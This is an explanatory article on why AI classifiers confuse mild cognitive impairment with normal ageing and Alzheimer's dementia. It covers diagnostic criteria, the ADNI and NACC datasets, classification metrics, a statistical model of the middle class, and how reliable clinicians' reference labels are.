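# Why automated classifiers confuse mild cognitive impairment with normal ageing and Alzheimer's dementia, and what this means for AI screening

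## What mild cognitive impairment is, and what a three-class classifier is asked to do

Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is a clinical label for people whose memory or thinking has measurably declined but who still manage everyday life essentially on their own. It lies between normal ageing and dementia, in which the decline is severe enough that a person can no longer live independently. Alzheimer's disease is the most common cause of dementia. *Mild Cognitive Impairment*, a British consensus statement (Dunne, Aarsland and colleagues, 2020), cites an American estimate that 25% of people aged 80 to 84 have MCI.

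Researchers have built many AI systems, called classifiers, that sort people into three classes: cognitively normal (CN), mild cognitive impairment (MCI) and Alzheimer's dementia. A classifier takes in brain scans, test scores, speech recordings or a mixture of these and returns one of the three classes. Developers train it on people whom clinicians have already diagnosed, then test it on other diagnosed people, using the clinicians' diagnosis as the reference label. These classifiers usually do worst on MCI, and nearly all their errors confuse adjacent classes, such as labelling a normal person as having MCI or a person with MCI as having dementia. How much of this error is due to the software depends on how clinicians define MCI.

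### The two borders

Clinicians distinguish MCI from normal cognition by test performance, because a person with MCI does worse than others of the same age and education. The distinction between MCI and dementia depends on whether the person is still independent, which no memory test can determine. A clinician has to find out, often from a relative, whether the person still copes with money, cooking and shopping.

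In 1999, Ronald Petersen's group at the Mayo Clinic published the criteria for MCI from which later ones developed. These criteria centred on memory. According to *Subjective cognitive decline, mild cognitive impairment, and dementia*, a set of recommendations from the Brazilian Academy of Neurology, the 1999 criteria combined a complaint with memory scores usually 1.5 standard deviations below the average for age and education. An international group that met in Stockholm in 2003 widened the concept to include other mental abilities. Under its criteria, known as the Winblad criteria after Bengt Winblad and restated in *Assessing and disclosing test results for ‘mild cognitive impairment’* (Saunders, Ritchie and colleagues, 2022), decline across repeated tests can count as evidence, and slight trouble with complex tasks does not rule MCI out.

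The US National Institute on Aging and the Alzheimer's Association (NIA-AA) then set up a workgroup, whose 2011 criteria describe almost the same syndrome as Petersen's. Albert, DeKosky and colleagues (2011), in *The diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment due to Alzheimer’s disease*, require that

- the patient, someone who knows the patient well, or a clinician is concerned about a change;
- performance in at least one area of cognition is lower than age and education would predict;
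- the person remains independent in daily life;
- the person does not have dementia.

People with MCI typically score 1 to 1.5 standard deviations below average, but Albert and colleagues describe this range as a guideline, not a cut-off. They warn that "sharp demarcations" are difficult both between normal ageing and MCI and between MCI and dementia, and they leave the decision to clinical judgement.

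The border between normal ageing and mild cognitive impairment is imprecise. If scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of healthy people fall more than one standard deviation below the average on any given test, and about 7% fall more than 1.5 below. Dunne and colleagues point out that many of that 7% have always scored low and have stable, normal cognition. A very able person, however, can decline considerably before scoring that low.

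The word "independence" makes the upper border, between MCI and dementia, hard to draw. Albert and colleagues accept that people with MCI may be slower and make more mistakes when they pay bills, prepare a meal or shop, as long as they need minimal help. *Brief reviews* summarises a study in which John Morris, an Alzheimer's researcher at Washington University, examined how this allowance could affect existing diagnoses. He compared the new wording with ratings of daily function in the records of US Alzheimer's centres from 2005 to 2011, which included 6,209 people with probable Alzheimer's disease. Under the new wording, 99.8% of the people with very mild Alzheimer's dementia could have received an MCI label instead, as could 92.7% of those with mild dementia. Clinicians would probably relabel far fewer people in practice, but the criteria as written barely separate MCI from the milder stages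 of dementia.

Outside research, many clinicians rely on the American psychiatric manual's "mild neurocognitive disorder". *Conventional and neuropsychological criteria for mild cognitive impairment show similar prognostic value* notes that the manual does not clearly define the level of impairment needed for this diagnosis, and that formal testing is preferred but not required. Doctors also disagree about whether MCI is a diagnosis. Saunders and colleagues interviewed 19 old-age psychiatrists in Scotland, 16 of whom used the term with patients. Eight of the 16 considered it a diagnosis and eight a description.

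### The scales and the datasets

Four instruments recur throughout this field.

- The Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) is a short test of orientation, memory, attention and language, with a maximum of 30 points.
- The Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) also runs to 30 points but has harder items, including some on planning.
- The Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR) is a clinician's rating, based on interviews with the patient and an informant. A score of 0 is normal and 1 is mild dementia; *Early Dementia Screening* describes 0.5 as mild, consistent forgetfulness with doubtful or mild impairment of independent function. Adding up the ratings for six separate areas gives a finer score, the "sum of boxes".
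- The Functional Activities Questionnaire (FAQ) records how well a person handles tasks such as finances and shopping, as an informant sees it. Higher is worse, and researchers often treat 6 or more as significant impairment.

Dunne and colleagues caution that people with the mildest impairment, or with high ability before they declined, may still score near the top of both the MMSE and the MoCA because of ceiling effects.

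Most three-class classifiers learn from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), which has followed volunteers in the United States and Canada since 2004. ADNI (2023) planned its fourth phase for up to 750 new participants and 750 returning ones, aged 55 to 90, at about 65 sites. ADNI turns the general criteria into something close to a checklist: a complaint, one memory test, the MMSE, the CDR and a clinician's judgement. In the memory test, the participant hears a short story and retells it after a delay. Mayo Clinic's *Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative 4* lists the entry rules, shown here for people with 16 or more years of education.

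| | CN | MCI | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory complaint | optional | required | required |
| Delayed story recall (maximum 25) | 9 or more | 11 or less | 11 or less |
| MMSE | 24–30 | 24–30 | 20–28 |
| CDR | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 or 1 |
| Clinician's judgement | no significant impairment | too well preserved for a dementia diagnosis | meets the 2011 NIA-AA dementia criteria |

The ranges overlap, so a person with a memory complaint who recalls 10 points of the story and scores 26 on the MMSE could enter any of the three groups. A CDR of 0 would point to CN. A CDR of 0.5 would leave both MCI and dementia open, and the site physician would have to decide whether the person's daily functioning was preserved well enough for a diagnosis of MCI. ADNI's label can therefore depend on a clinician's rating at both borders, with the test scores only narrowing the choice.

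The enrolment rules have also changed over the years. In the protocol for its second phase, ADNI (2015) divided MCI into early and late groups by the story score (9 to 11 against 8 or less, for the same level of education) and capped the MMSE for the dementia group at 26 instead of 28. It later merged the two MCI groups. A developer who pools all the phases therefore trains on an MCI class whose members were enrolled under somewhat different rules.

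The National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC) collects standard records from federally funded Alzheimer's research centres across the United States, but it has no equivalent of ADNI's single memory test. According to *Evidence for the Utility of Actuarial Neuropsychological Criteria Across the Continuum*, a consensus team or a single physician makes the diagnosis after reviewing everything known about the person, each centre follows its own protocol, and a person can have MCI without any memory impairment. NACC also has a fourth category, "impaired, not MCI", for people who fit neither normal cognition nor the MCI criteria. A three-class scheme has to place these people in one of its classes, and that study put them in the normal group.

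OASIS-3, from the Open Access Series of Imaging Studies, has fewer participants than ADNI, and they are healthier overall. Developers often use it to test classifiers they have trained on ADNI. The OASIS-3 sample in *MEMOIR-VLM* (Gidwani, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) had 751 normal and 297 impaired people.

Of the three class names, "normal" and "MCI" describe only severity, while "Alzheimer's dementia" also specifies a cause. Dunne and colleagues call MCI a syndrome "agnostic of aetiology", meaning that the label does not specify what produced the decline. Depression, vascular disease or other physical illness can all contribute, and some people with MCI have no neurodegenerative disease. A person with normal cognition can also have Alzheimer's pathology, the amyloid and tau changes in the brain.

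ADNI reduces the mismatch by selecting its participants. According to ADNI's *Diagnostic Cohorts*, the study screens out people whose dementia probably comes from a stroke, Parkinson's disease or frontotemporal dementia, and its entry rules also keep most other neurological disease out of the MCI group. But none of the requirements in the table is a test for amyloid or tau, so two people with the same MCI label may have quite different brains, which affects what a classifier can learn from each kind of input. As Gidwani and colleagues observe, cognitive scores reflect how someone functions now and not the underlying biology, while a structural MRI scan captures the loss of brain tissue. The scan and the scores can therefore point to different classes for the same person even when neither is faulty.

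### Reading a confusion matrix

MEMOIR-VLM, which Gidwani and colleagues built at the University of Southern California, is a recent and fairly typical example. They trained it on 1,889 ADNI participants and tested it on 474 others. For each person, the model received an MRI scan, a second scan of the brain's white matter if one existed, cognitive scores, and the person's variant of APOE, a gene that affects the risk of Alzheimer's. A confusion matrix shows the results, with a row for each reference label and a column for each class the model can return.

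| Reference label | Put in CN | Put in MCI | Put in dementia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN | 119 | 48 | 1 | 168 |
| MCI | 40 | 90 | 33 | 163 |
| Dementia | 2 | 18 | 123 | 143 |

These counts come from the first version of the model, which used the CDR sum of boxes as an input even though ADNI bases its labels partly on the CDR. The corrected model did slightly worse overall.

Reading along a row gives recall (also called sensitivity), the share of people with a given reference label whom the classifier puts in that class. Recall was 71% for CN (119 of 168), 55% for MCI (90 of 163) and 86% for dementia (123 of 143). The model put 24.5% of the people with MCI in the normal class and 20.2% in the dementia class. It confused CN with dementia, in either direction, for only three of the 474 people. Assigning the same number of each label at random would have produced about 104 such errors,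 so the model had learned the order of the classes, but it could not place the borders between them where the clinicians had.

Reading down a column gives precision, or positive predictive value, which is the share of people assigned to a class who have that reference label. The model classified 156 people as MCI and 90 of them had that label, so its precision was 58%, compared with 74% for CN and 78% for dementia. Precision changes with the mix of people tested, and this test set had roughly a third of each class, unlike the general population. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either is low. It was 0.72 for CN, 0.56 for MCI and 0.82 for dementia, and the plain average, macro F1, was 0.70.

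Accuracy is the share of people the model classified correctly, here 332 of 474, or 70.0%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the three recalls, so each class counts equally whatever its size. It was 70.7%, compared with 33% for guessing, and fell to 68.2% in the corrected model. With MCI left out, the first version reached 93.3% in telling CN from dementia.

A classifier normally gives each person a score for every class, then picks one class. The one-versus-rest AUC for MCI is the chance that a randomly chosen person with MCI gets a higher MCI score than a randomly chosen person without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Authors usually average the AUCs for the three classes. Gidwani and colleagues report 0.865 for the three-class task, which looks much better than 55% recall for MCI. This is partly because AUC measures only how well the scores rank people, regardless of where the cut-offs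 fall, and partly because the two easier classes raise the average.

Kappa measures agreement after removing what chance alone would produce. With the row and column totals above, chance would give 33.3% agreement, so kappa is (0.700 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333), or 0.55. Researchers also use kappa to measure agreement between two doctors, so it is useful for comparing a classifier with clinicians. Plain kappa treats every error alike. Weighted kappa penalises errors more the further they are from the right class, and with the usual squared weights the same table gives 0.76. The two values differ so much because the table has almost no errors between normal ageing and dementia, so a reader needs to know which kappa a study used.

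A classifier with 70% accuracy could find 70% of every class or, like this one, 86% of one class and 55% of another. A program that classified every normal person and every person with dementia correctly but never predicted MCI would miss all 163 people with MCI in this test set. Its accuracy would still be 65.6% and its balanced accuracy 66.7%, only a few points below the real model's. Macro F1 would fall much further, to about 0.53 if the missed cases split evenly between the other two classes. But macro F1 doesn't identify which class went wrong, so the study has to report recall and precision for MCI separately.

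## Statistical theory: why the middle class on a continuous scale is the hardest to recover

A classifier can do worst on MCI even when nothing is wrong with the software. If three groups overlap along a single scale of severity, people in the middle group can be misclassified into the group on either side, while each end group has only one neighbour. The size of this effect can be calculated with simple arithmetic, and it is large enough to produce a confusion matrix much like MEMOIR-VLM's.

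### One score and two borders

Suppose a test gives everyone a single severity score, where higher is worse. Within each class, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0 for CN, d for MCI and 2d for dementia, so the averages of neighbouring classes are d standard deviations apart. All three classes are equally common.

A classifier using such a score does best by choosing the class whose curve is highest at the observed value. Neighbouring curves cross halfway between their averages, so the best borders are d/2 and 3d/2.

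Recall then depends on Φ(z), the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its average. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%.

- A normal person is classified correctly if their score is below d/2, which has probability Φ(d/2). By symmetry, recall for dementia is the same.
- The MCI average is d, with a border d/2 away on each side. A share 1 − Φ(d/2) of the class falls below the lower border and an equal share above the upper one, which leaves a recall of 2Φ(d/2) − 1.

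The error rate for MCI is therefore exactly twice the rate for either end class, whatever the value of d.

| Separation | CN recall | MCI recall | Dementia recall | Accuracy | Each end class mistaken for the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1 | 69% | 38% | 69% | 59% | 6.7% |
| d = 1.5 | 77% | 55% | 77% | 70% | 1.2% |

These separations are realistic for a single cognitive test, since people with MCI typically score 1 to 1.5 standard deviations below average. For MCI recall to reach 90%, the separation d would have to be about 3.3 standard deviations.

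Even a perfectly typical MCI score is weak evidence of MCI. At a score of exactly d, the probability that the person has MCI is 1 / (1 + 2e^(−d²/2)), which is 45% for d = 1 and 61% for d = 1.5. No other score gives a higher probability of MCI. The classes at the ends of the scale have no such limit, because a low enough score makes CN almost certain.

### The AUC for the middle class

AUC doesn't depend on where the borders are, but it is also low for MCI. If the classifier ranks people by severity, the AUC for MCI against everyone else is exactly 0.5, because half of the others tend to score lower than people with MCI and half higher. The best ranking for detecting MCI is by how close each person's score is to the MCI average.

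To find the AUC of that ranking, draw one person with MCI and one from another class, say dementia. Let U be the first person's score minus d, and V the second person's score minus d. The ranking is right when U is closer to zero than V is, that is, when (V − U)(V + U) is positive. Both V − U and V + U follow bell curves with average d and standard deviation √2, and they are independent. Each is positive with probability p = Φ(d/√2). Their product is positive when both have the same sign, so the AUC for MCI is p² + (1 − p)². Drawing the second person from the CN class gives the same result.

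For an end class, half of the other people are one step away and half are two steps away, so the AUC is the average of Φ(d/√2) and Φ(2d/√2). At d = 1, the AUC is 0.84 for an end class and 0.64 for MCI. At d = 1.5, it is 0.92 for an end class and 0.75 for MCI.

### Comparison with a real classifier

At d = 1.5 the model would put 23% of people with MCI in each neighbouring class, close to MEMOIR-VLM's 24.5% and 20.2%. Gidwani and colleagues also ran their classifier on the brain scans alone, without the cognitive scores and genetic data, and those results are close to the d = 1 case.

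| | Model, d = 1 | MEMOIR-VLM, scans only | Model, d = 1.5 | MEMOIR-VLM, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, three classes | 58.9% | 59.8% | 69.8% | 70.7% |
| Average AUC, three classes | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.864 | 0.865 |
| Balanced accuracy, CN against dementia | 84.1% | 84.8% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

The agreement is striking for a model with one adjustable number, but the model is only an illustration. The values 1 and 1.5 are round numbers, not fitted estimates, and other arrangements of the classes could give the same averages. The model also wrongly gives both end classes the same recall, whereas in the matrix MEMOIR-VLM did much better on dementia than on the normal group.

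### How class sizes move the borders

Classes are rarely the same size, and a classifier that maximises accuracy takes their sizes into account. Let the shares of CN, MCI and dementia be π0, π1 and π2. The best classifier now multiplies each curve by its class's share before choosing the highest, which moves the borders to

- d/2 + ln(π0/π1)/d between CN and MCI;
- 3d/2 − ln(π2/π1)/d between MCI and dementia.

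As MCI becomes rarer, its lower border rises and its upper border falls. They meet when ln(π0π2/π1²) equals d², and from then on the classifier never predicts MCI.

If the shares of CN, MCI and dementia are 40%, 20% and 40% and d = 1, the logarithm is ln 4, or 1.39. Because this is more than 1, the most accurate classifier never predicts MCI. It splits everyone into CN and dementia at a score of 1, with 67% accuracy. Using the borders for equal classes would correctly identify 38% of the people with MCI but reduce overall accuracy to 63%. When the two end classes are the same size, the most accurate classifier stops predicting MCI once its share falls to about 23% at d = 1, or about 14% at d = 1.5.

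A large MCI class has the opposite effect. With shares of 25%, 50% and 25% at d = 1, recall for MCI rises to 77% and recall for each end class falls to 42%, although the test is no better than before. Two studies with equally informative data can therefore report very different MCI recall if they recruited the three groups in different proportions.

*Noncrossing Ordinal Classification* (Qiao, 2015) describes the same problem with American voters. Few voters live in "purple" swing states, so a rule that picks the most likely class tends to assign those voters to a red or blue state instead. Qiao's alternative is to pick the median class, which is found by adding up the class probabilities in order until the total passes one half. In the 40/20/40 example, a person with a score of 1 has a 35% chance of being CN, 29% of MCI and 35% of dementia. Picking the most likely class would give CN or dementia,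 but the median class is MCI.

In that example, applying the median rule to everyone identifies 31% of the MCI class and lowers accuracy from 67% to 64%. It also halves the share of each end class mistaken for the other, from 16% to 8%. The most accurate classifier in the severity model uses the order of the classes perfectly and still misses MCI. Qiao attributes the neglect of the middle class to methods that ignore this order, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Accuracy treats an error of two classes the same as an error of one, so choosing the middle class to avoid larger errors does not improve it.

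Developers often deal with unequal classes by duplicating cases from the small class or giving them more weight. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* reports that, in logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities, these corrections did not improve AUC and made the models strongly overestimate the probability of the smaller class. We would expect this from the severity model, because reweighting moves the borders but leaves d unchanged.

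### A study that never predicted MCI

Unoka, Berente-Kerestély and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of verbal fluency measures*, tested 193 people in Budapest. They compared four groups: healthy controls, people with subjective cognitive decline (who notice a decline but score normally on standard tests), people with MCI and people with dementia. Each participant had one minute to name animals and another to list words beginning with M. A panel of clinicians made the diagnoses without seeing these scores.

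The researchers then used a regression model to predict each person's group from age, education and either the animal count, the M-word count or the difference between them. With each measure, recall for MCI was zero. Specificity, the share of people without MCI whom the model kept out of the MCI class, was 1.000, so the model never predicted MCI. The results for animal naming were as follows.

| Group | People | Average number of animals | Standard deviation | Recall |
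|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy controls | 72 | 23.0 | 4.7 | 60% |
| Subjective decline | 67 | 21.1 | 5.5 | 45% |
| MCI | 16 | 14.1 | 6.7 | 0% |
| Dementia | 38 | 9.8 | 5.3 | 79% |

Poor separation alone can't explain why the model found none of the MCI group. The subjective-decline group is only about 0.4 standard deviations from the controls, yet the model found 45% of it. The MCI group is further from its neighbours, about 1.2 standard deviations from subjective decline and 0.7 from dementia, but it is much smaller.

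A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads supports this. It assumes that each group's scores follow a bell curve, weights the curves by group size, and leaves out age and education. A person who names 14 animals, the MCI group's average, is more than twice as likely to have subjective decline as MCI, and also more than twice as likely to have dementia as MCI. MCI is not the most likely group at any plausible score. If the four groups were the same size, MCI would be the most likely group at 14, 15 and 16 animals, and the model would identify about a fifth of the people with MCI. The unequal group sizes are therefore enough to produce a recall of zero for MCI, but recall would still be low if the groups were equal.

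Unoka and colleagues say the poor result for MCI is probably due to the small sample. That could mean the sample had too few people with MCI or that they made up too small a share of it, and these problems have different remedies. Recruiting ten times as many people in the same proportions would make the averages more precise, but there would still be no range of scores classified as MCI. Changing the proportions or the class weights would create one.

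The small number of people with MCI, only 16, also makes the gap of 4.3 animals between the MCI and dementia averages uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 8, so the true separation could be negligible or quite large. The researchers report no run with reweighted groups, which would have directly tested the effect of group size. Animal naming still ranked people with MCI better than chance, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.231 against 0.083 for random guessing, so the score carried some information about MCI even though the model never used that label.

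### Which errors more data can remove

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach with a given set of inputs. In the severity model with equal classes, it is 41% at d = 1 and 30% at d = 1.5. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, call the best achievable performance the "irreducible component of the error" and point out that when a classifier is already close to that limit, further training or a larger model is unlikely to help.

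More training data can correct a badly placed border. Suppose d = 1.5 and a developer with few examples sets the lower border 0.3 too high. Recall for MCI falls from 55% to 45%, and recall for CN rises from 77% to 85%. Accuracy falls only from 69.8% to 69.1%, so a developer who watches only accuracy could easily miss the error. Correcting the border would restore the ten points of MCI recall but lose the eight points gained in CN recall.

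Only better measurement can increase the separation the inputs allow. If two tests each have d = 1 and their scores vary independently within each class, their combined separation is √2, or 1.41. Recall for MCI then rises from 38% to 52%, and recall for the end classes also improves. Real cognitive tests overlap in what they measure, so a second one usually adds less.

The distinction is less clear for brain scans, because a neural network has to learn to turn an image into a severity score. If it learns badly, its score has a smaller d than the scan allows, and more data or a better model could help. Gidwani and colleagues suspect that this happened to MEMOIR-VLM. It could barely tell men from women (balanced accuracy 57.5%), although sex is normally easy to read from an MRI scan. Its scans-only result is therefore a poor guide to the best accuracy MRI allows.

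The evidence of a limit is stronger for the cognitive scores. A small neural network that used only the clinical data reached a balanced accuracy of 70.5%, and an automated model-building tool with the same data reached 69.9%, compared with 68.2% for the corrected MEMOIR-VLM. None of the differences was statistically reliable. Such different methods reached about the same accuracy, so the inputs are probably the limit, though all three methods could share a weakness.

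The limit is hard to measure directly because an exact calculation requires the true distribution of every class, which *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* notes that researchers rarely know. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) estimates the limit for two-class problems by using probabilities in place of fixed labels. If a case has a 70% chance of belonging to one class, even the best classifier will be wrong about such cases 30% of the time. Averaging the chance of error over all cases gives the Bayes error. For MCI, the probabilities could come from asking many clinicians to diagnose the same person independently. But if the probabilities are inaccurate, the estimate will be too. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) shows an estimate made this way that was higher than the error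 rate of an existing image classifier, which is impossible for a true lower limit.

### Where the model breaks down

The severity model treats the classes as three separate groups, but it may be more realistic to treat severity as one continuous range that clinicians divide with two cuts. Statisticians call this a threshold model, and *Ordinal Regression as Structured Classification* (2019) describes how such models learn the positions of the cuts from data.

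The middle class also does worst when severity follows a single bell curve across the whole population, two cuts divide the population into equal thirds, and a test has a correlation of 0.8 with true severity. Dividing the test scores into thirds then recovers about 72% of each end group and 50% of the middle group. In this version, a perfect test would remove all the errors, provided that clinicians always cut in the same place.

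Medical statisticians have long warned against such cuts. In *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, Altman and Royston (2006) point out that a cut-off treats people just either side of it as very different when they are very similar. Splitting a measurement at its median loses as much statistical power as discarding a third of the data. They recommend keeping the measurement continuous or, failing that, using several categories. Three-class diagnosis discards less information than a two-way split, but a person just inside the MCI range still gets the same label as someone on the verge of dementia.

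Real classes are also unevenly spaced. *Establishing tau-PET cut-points for cognitive diagnosis with 18 F-PI-2620* compared brain scan measures of Alzheimer's pathology in 879 people using the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. An amyloid measure scored 0.76 for distinguishing normal cognition from dementia, but no measure reached 0.35 for distinguishing normal cognition from MCI. If each group's values follow a bell curve of equal width, dementia is about 2.35 standard deviations from normal cognition and MCI is less than 0.91.

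The middle class has the lowest recall even when the spacing is uneven. If the two gaps are a and b, recall for equally common classes is Φ(a/2) for CN, Φ(b/2) for dementia and Φ(a/2) + Φ(b/2) − 1 for MCI. Recall for MCI is always the smallest because neither Φ can reach 1. With gaps of 0.91 and 1.44, recall would be 68% for CN, 44% for MCI and 76% for dementia.

Unequal spread could change the result. At d = 1.5, if scores in the MCI class had half the standard deviation of those in the other two, its recall would be 84%, against 79% for each end class. But MCI has many causes, which is a reason to expect its scores to vary widely, and in the Budapest study animal-naming scores did vary most in the MCI group. MMSE scores in that study varied less in the MCI group than in the controls, with standard deviations of 0.63 and 1.03, but the panel had used the MMSE when making the diagnoses, so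 selection may have narrowed the range.

The argument would fail if some marker were high in MCI and low in both normal ageing and dementia, because MCI would no longer lie between the other two classes and a classifier could recognise it directly. The clinical definition gives no reason to expect such a marker, since it describes MCI as more decline than in normal ageing and less than in dementia. Almost none of MEMOIR-VLM's errors confused CN with dementia, which also suggests a single scale.

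## How reliable the MCI label is: agreement between raters, re-examination, follow-up and biomarkers

The severity model assumes that every reference label is correct, but the labels come from clinical assessments, and a second assessment of the same person can give a different result. A classifier can therefore be marked wrong for an answer that another clinician would have given. The MCI label is informative, since people who have it develop dementia far more often than others their age. But it is also noisy, especially at the border with normal ageing, which limits both what a classifier can learn and how accurate it can appear.

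### Agreement between clinicians

Tuokko and Gabriel (2006), in *Neuropsychological detection of cognitive impairment*, measured agreement among 24 neuropsychologists at 18 centres of a Canadian study of ageing. Each neuropsychologist read a participant's test results and other records and decided whether the person was cognitively impaired. A second neuropsychologist judged the same material for 117 randomly chosen cases. The two agreed on 77.7% of these cases. Chance would have produced about 56% agreement, so kappa was only 0.49.

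On all eight cognitive measures, the average score of the people the raters disagreed about fell between the averages of those both raters called normal and those both called impaired. On five of the measures, these disputed cases differed reliably from the agreed impaired cases but not from the agreed normal ones. Raters therefore disagreed mostly about people near the border, many of whom scored much like normal people.

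If the two raters made mistakes independently and equally often, 77.7% agreement would mean that each was right about 87% of the time (0.87² + 0.13² is roughly 0.78). A perfect classifier would then score about 87% against either rater's labels. The raters' real accuracy could well be lower, because two people who read the same file can be misled by the same details.

Later studies found better agreement. In *Neurological Disorders in Central Spain*, 27 neurologists, eight of them still in training, read 30 case histories and chose between normal cognition, MCI and dementia. *Neurological Disorders in Central Spain, Second Survey* gives a kappa of 0.76. *Incidence of dementia among individuals 70 years and older in Norway* reports a kappa of 0.67 for a panel of experts who sorted 55 cases chosen for their complexity. The highest kappa, 0.835, is in *High inter-rater reliability in consensus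 diagnoses and overall assessment*, where reviewers checked the diagnoses of 42 participants in the Asian Cohort for Alzheimer's Disease and agreed with the original site 88% of the time.

These numbers are less reassuring about MCI than they look, because all three studies include people with dementia and people who are plainly well, and agreement on those cases raises the overall kappa. None of the figures measures agreement on the border between MCI and normal cognition alone. The Norwegian panel agreed better on dementia alone (0.75) than on all the categories together, which suggests that more of its disagreement was over the categories short of dementia. Agreement was also poor near the border between MCI and dementia, where the Spanish neurologists reached a kappa of only 0.34 on which cases of dementia were mild.

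Agreement also falls when the second rater is not a specialist. In one feasibility study, primary care doctors with brief training assessed 119 people whom an expert committee had already diagnosed. The doctors agreed with the committee on whether a person had memory-related MCI in 72.3% of cases (kappa 0.42). They recognised 31 of the committee's 50 MCI cases and tended to underrate impairment.

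Most of these exercises gave the raters identical information, which removes two large sources of variation: how the patient performs on the day and what a relative tells the clinician. Two separate, complete assessments would probably agree less often.

### Re-scoring ADNI's participants

Besides the story test, ADNI gives its participants further tests that are not used in the entry diagnosis. Edmonds, Delano-Wood and colleagues (2015), in *Susceptibility of the conventional criteria for MCI to false positive diagnostic errors*, used six scores from these tests to re-examine 825 people whom ADNI had labelled MCI. The scores covered naming, attention, planning and memory for a list of words. After adjusting the scores for age and education, the researchers used cluster analysis to sort people with similar profiles into groups, and found four.

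| Group | People | Share of the MCI class | Progressed to dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory problems only | 288 | 34.9% | 35% |
| Mainly naming problems | 153 | 18.5% | 41% |
| Planning problems, with others | 102 | 12.4% | 56% |
| Within normal limits | 282 | 34.2% | 11% |

A third of the MCI class, 282 people, performed normally on the fuller tests, and few of them developed dementia over an average follow-up of 23 months. Among the people who had given spinal fluid, about half the sample, this "cluster-derived normal" group had abnormal Alzheimer's markers no more often than healthy controls did. The same 282 people stayed together whether the researchers divided the sample into three, four or five clusters.

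A single low test score is an unreliable basis for a diagnosis, because some people score below the cut-off only because they are having a bad day. If ADNI selects people partly for one poor score, we should expect many of them to do better on other tests. This regression to the mean could produce a group like this one even if no clinician was careless.

But clustering groups people by their current scores, whereas the criteria for MCI concern decline from a person's earlier level, and someone can decline and still score normally. Of the 282 people in the group, 28 developed dementia, and 37.8% carried APOE ε4, the variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, compared with 27.7% of the controls. The controls were unusually healthy, because Edmonds and colleagues kept only people who had remained normal throughout their follow-up. The researchers accept that some of the group may go on to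 develop Alzheimer's, but maintain that the group's test scores do not justify an MCI diagnosis.

ADNI's clinicians rarely changed an MCI diagnosis back to normal at later visits, less often than one might expect if a third of the labels were wrong. In *Artificially low mild cognitive impairment to normal reversion rate*, Thomas, Eppig and colleagues (2019) found that only 24 of 788 people with MCI (3.0%) had a normal diagnosis a year later. About a third of the people who kept the MCI label no longer met ADNI's own entry criteria. The largest group of these, 148 people, now scored above the cut-off on the story test but still had a CDR of 0.5. If ADNI had applied its memory cut-off again, at least 21.8% of the MCI class would have returned to normal.

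Those 148 people recalled an average of 13.7 points of the story, the same as people who had been normal all along. On a separate word-list test, they neither differed from the normal group nor improved significantly over the year, so their poor story score at entry seems to have been at least partly due to chance. Their Alzheimer's markers were also similar to the normal group's. Even so, their risk of dementia over the following years was about six times that of the stable normal group, with a wide confidence interval of 2 to 17. For people who still met all the criteria, the risk was 36 times that of the stable normal group. The clinician's CDR rating evidently reflected something that the memory test did not detect, and treating all 148 labels as wrong would discard that information.

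An MCI label from a follow-up visit is therefore not equivalent to one from entry. Clinicians assigned the follow-up labels under a looser rule that depends more on the CDR, and a classifier trained on every visit learns from those labels too.

Some people labelled normal may also have MCI. In *“Missed” Mild Cognitive Impairment*, Edmonds, Delano-Wood and colleagues (2016) re-scored 520 ADNI participants who had been labelled normal. They counted a person as having MCI if two scores in the same area of cognition, or one score in each of three areas, fell more than one standard deviation below the average for the person's age. They also counted anyone who had serious trouble with daily tasks. Thirty-seven people (7.1%) met at least one of these criteria.

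The evidence that these 37 were real cases is weaker than the evidence about the 282. ADNI later diagnosed MCI in seven of the 35 with follow-up data (20%), but also in about 16% of the other normal participants, who had longer follow-up. The 37 also had less education than the rest, and the rule adjusted scores only for age, so some of them may always have scored low.

### Clinic diagnoses and test-score rules

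*Evidence for the Utility of Actuarial Neuropsychological Criteria* gives a fuller comparison, covering all three classes. It applied a fixed rule to 1,524 people whom NACC's centres had diagnosed. The rule required two low scores in one area of cognition for MCI, and low scores in at least two areas plus impaired daily function for dementia. The results form a confusion matrix.

| Clinic diagnosis | Rule gives CN | Rule gives MCI | Rule gives dementia | Total |
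|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN | 420 | 215 | 5 | 640 |
| MCI | 56 | 236 | 61 | 353 |
| Dementia | 10 | 117 | 404 | 531 |

The two methods agree on 69.6% of people, with a kappa of 0.55, and only 15 people are classed as normal by one method and as having dementia by the other. MEMOIR-VLM agrees with ADNI's labels 70.0% of the time, also with a kappa of 0.55. The datasets differ, so the match is partly a coincidence. Still, two reasonable ways of diagnosing the same people agree about as well as a typical classifier agrees with its reference labels.

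The class with the lowest agreement depends on which method is the reference. When the rule is the reference, the clinics had diagnosed MCI in only 42% of the people the rule classifies as MCI, compared with 86% agreement for each of the other two classes. When the clinic diagnosis is the reference, agreement on MCI is 67%, slightly higher than for normal cognition. The figures for MCI differ because the rule classifies many more people as MCI than the clinics did (568 against 353).

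Neither method can be treated as the correct diagnosis. The clinicians had seen the test scores, so the two diagnoses were not independent. The study also counted NACC's "impaired, not MCI" patients as normal, which probably explains some of the 215 people whom the rule moved from normal to MCI. Genetic data don't show which method was right either. In this disputed group, 35% carried APOE ε4, compared with 25% of the people both methods classified as normal and 46% of those both classified as MCI. After correction for multiple comparisons, the disputed group did not differ reliably from either of the other two.

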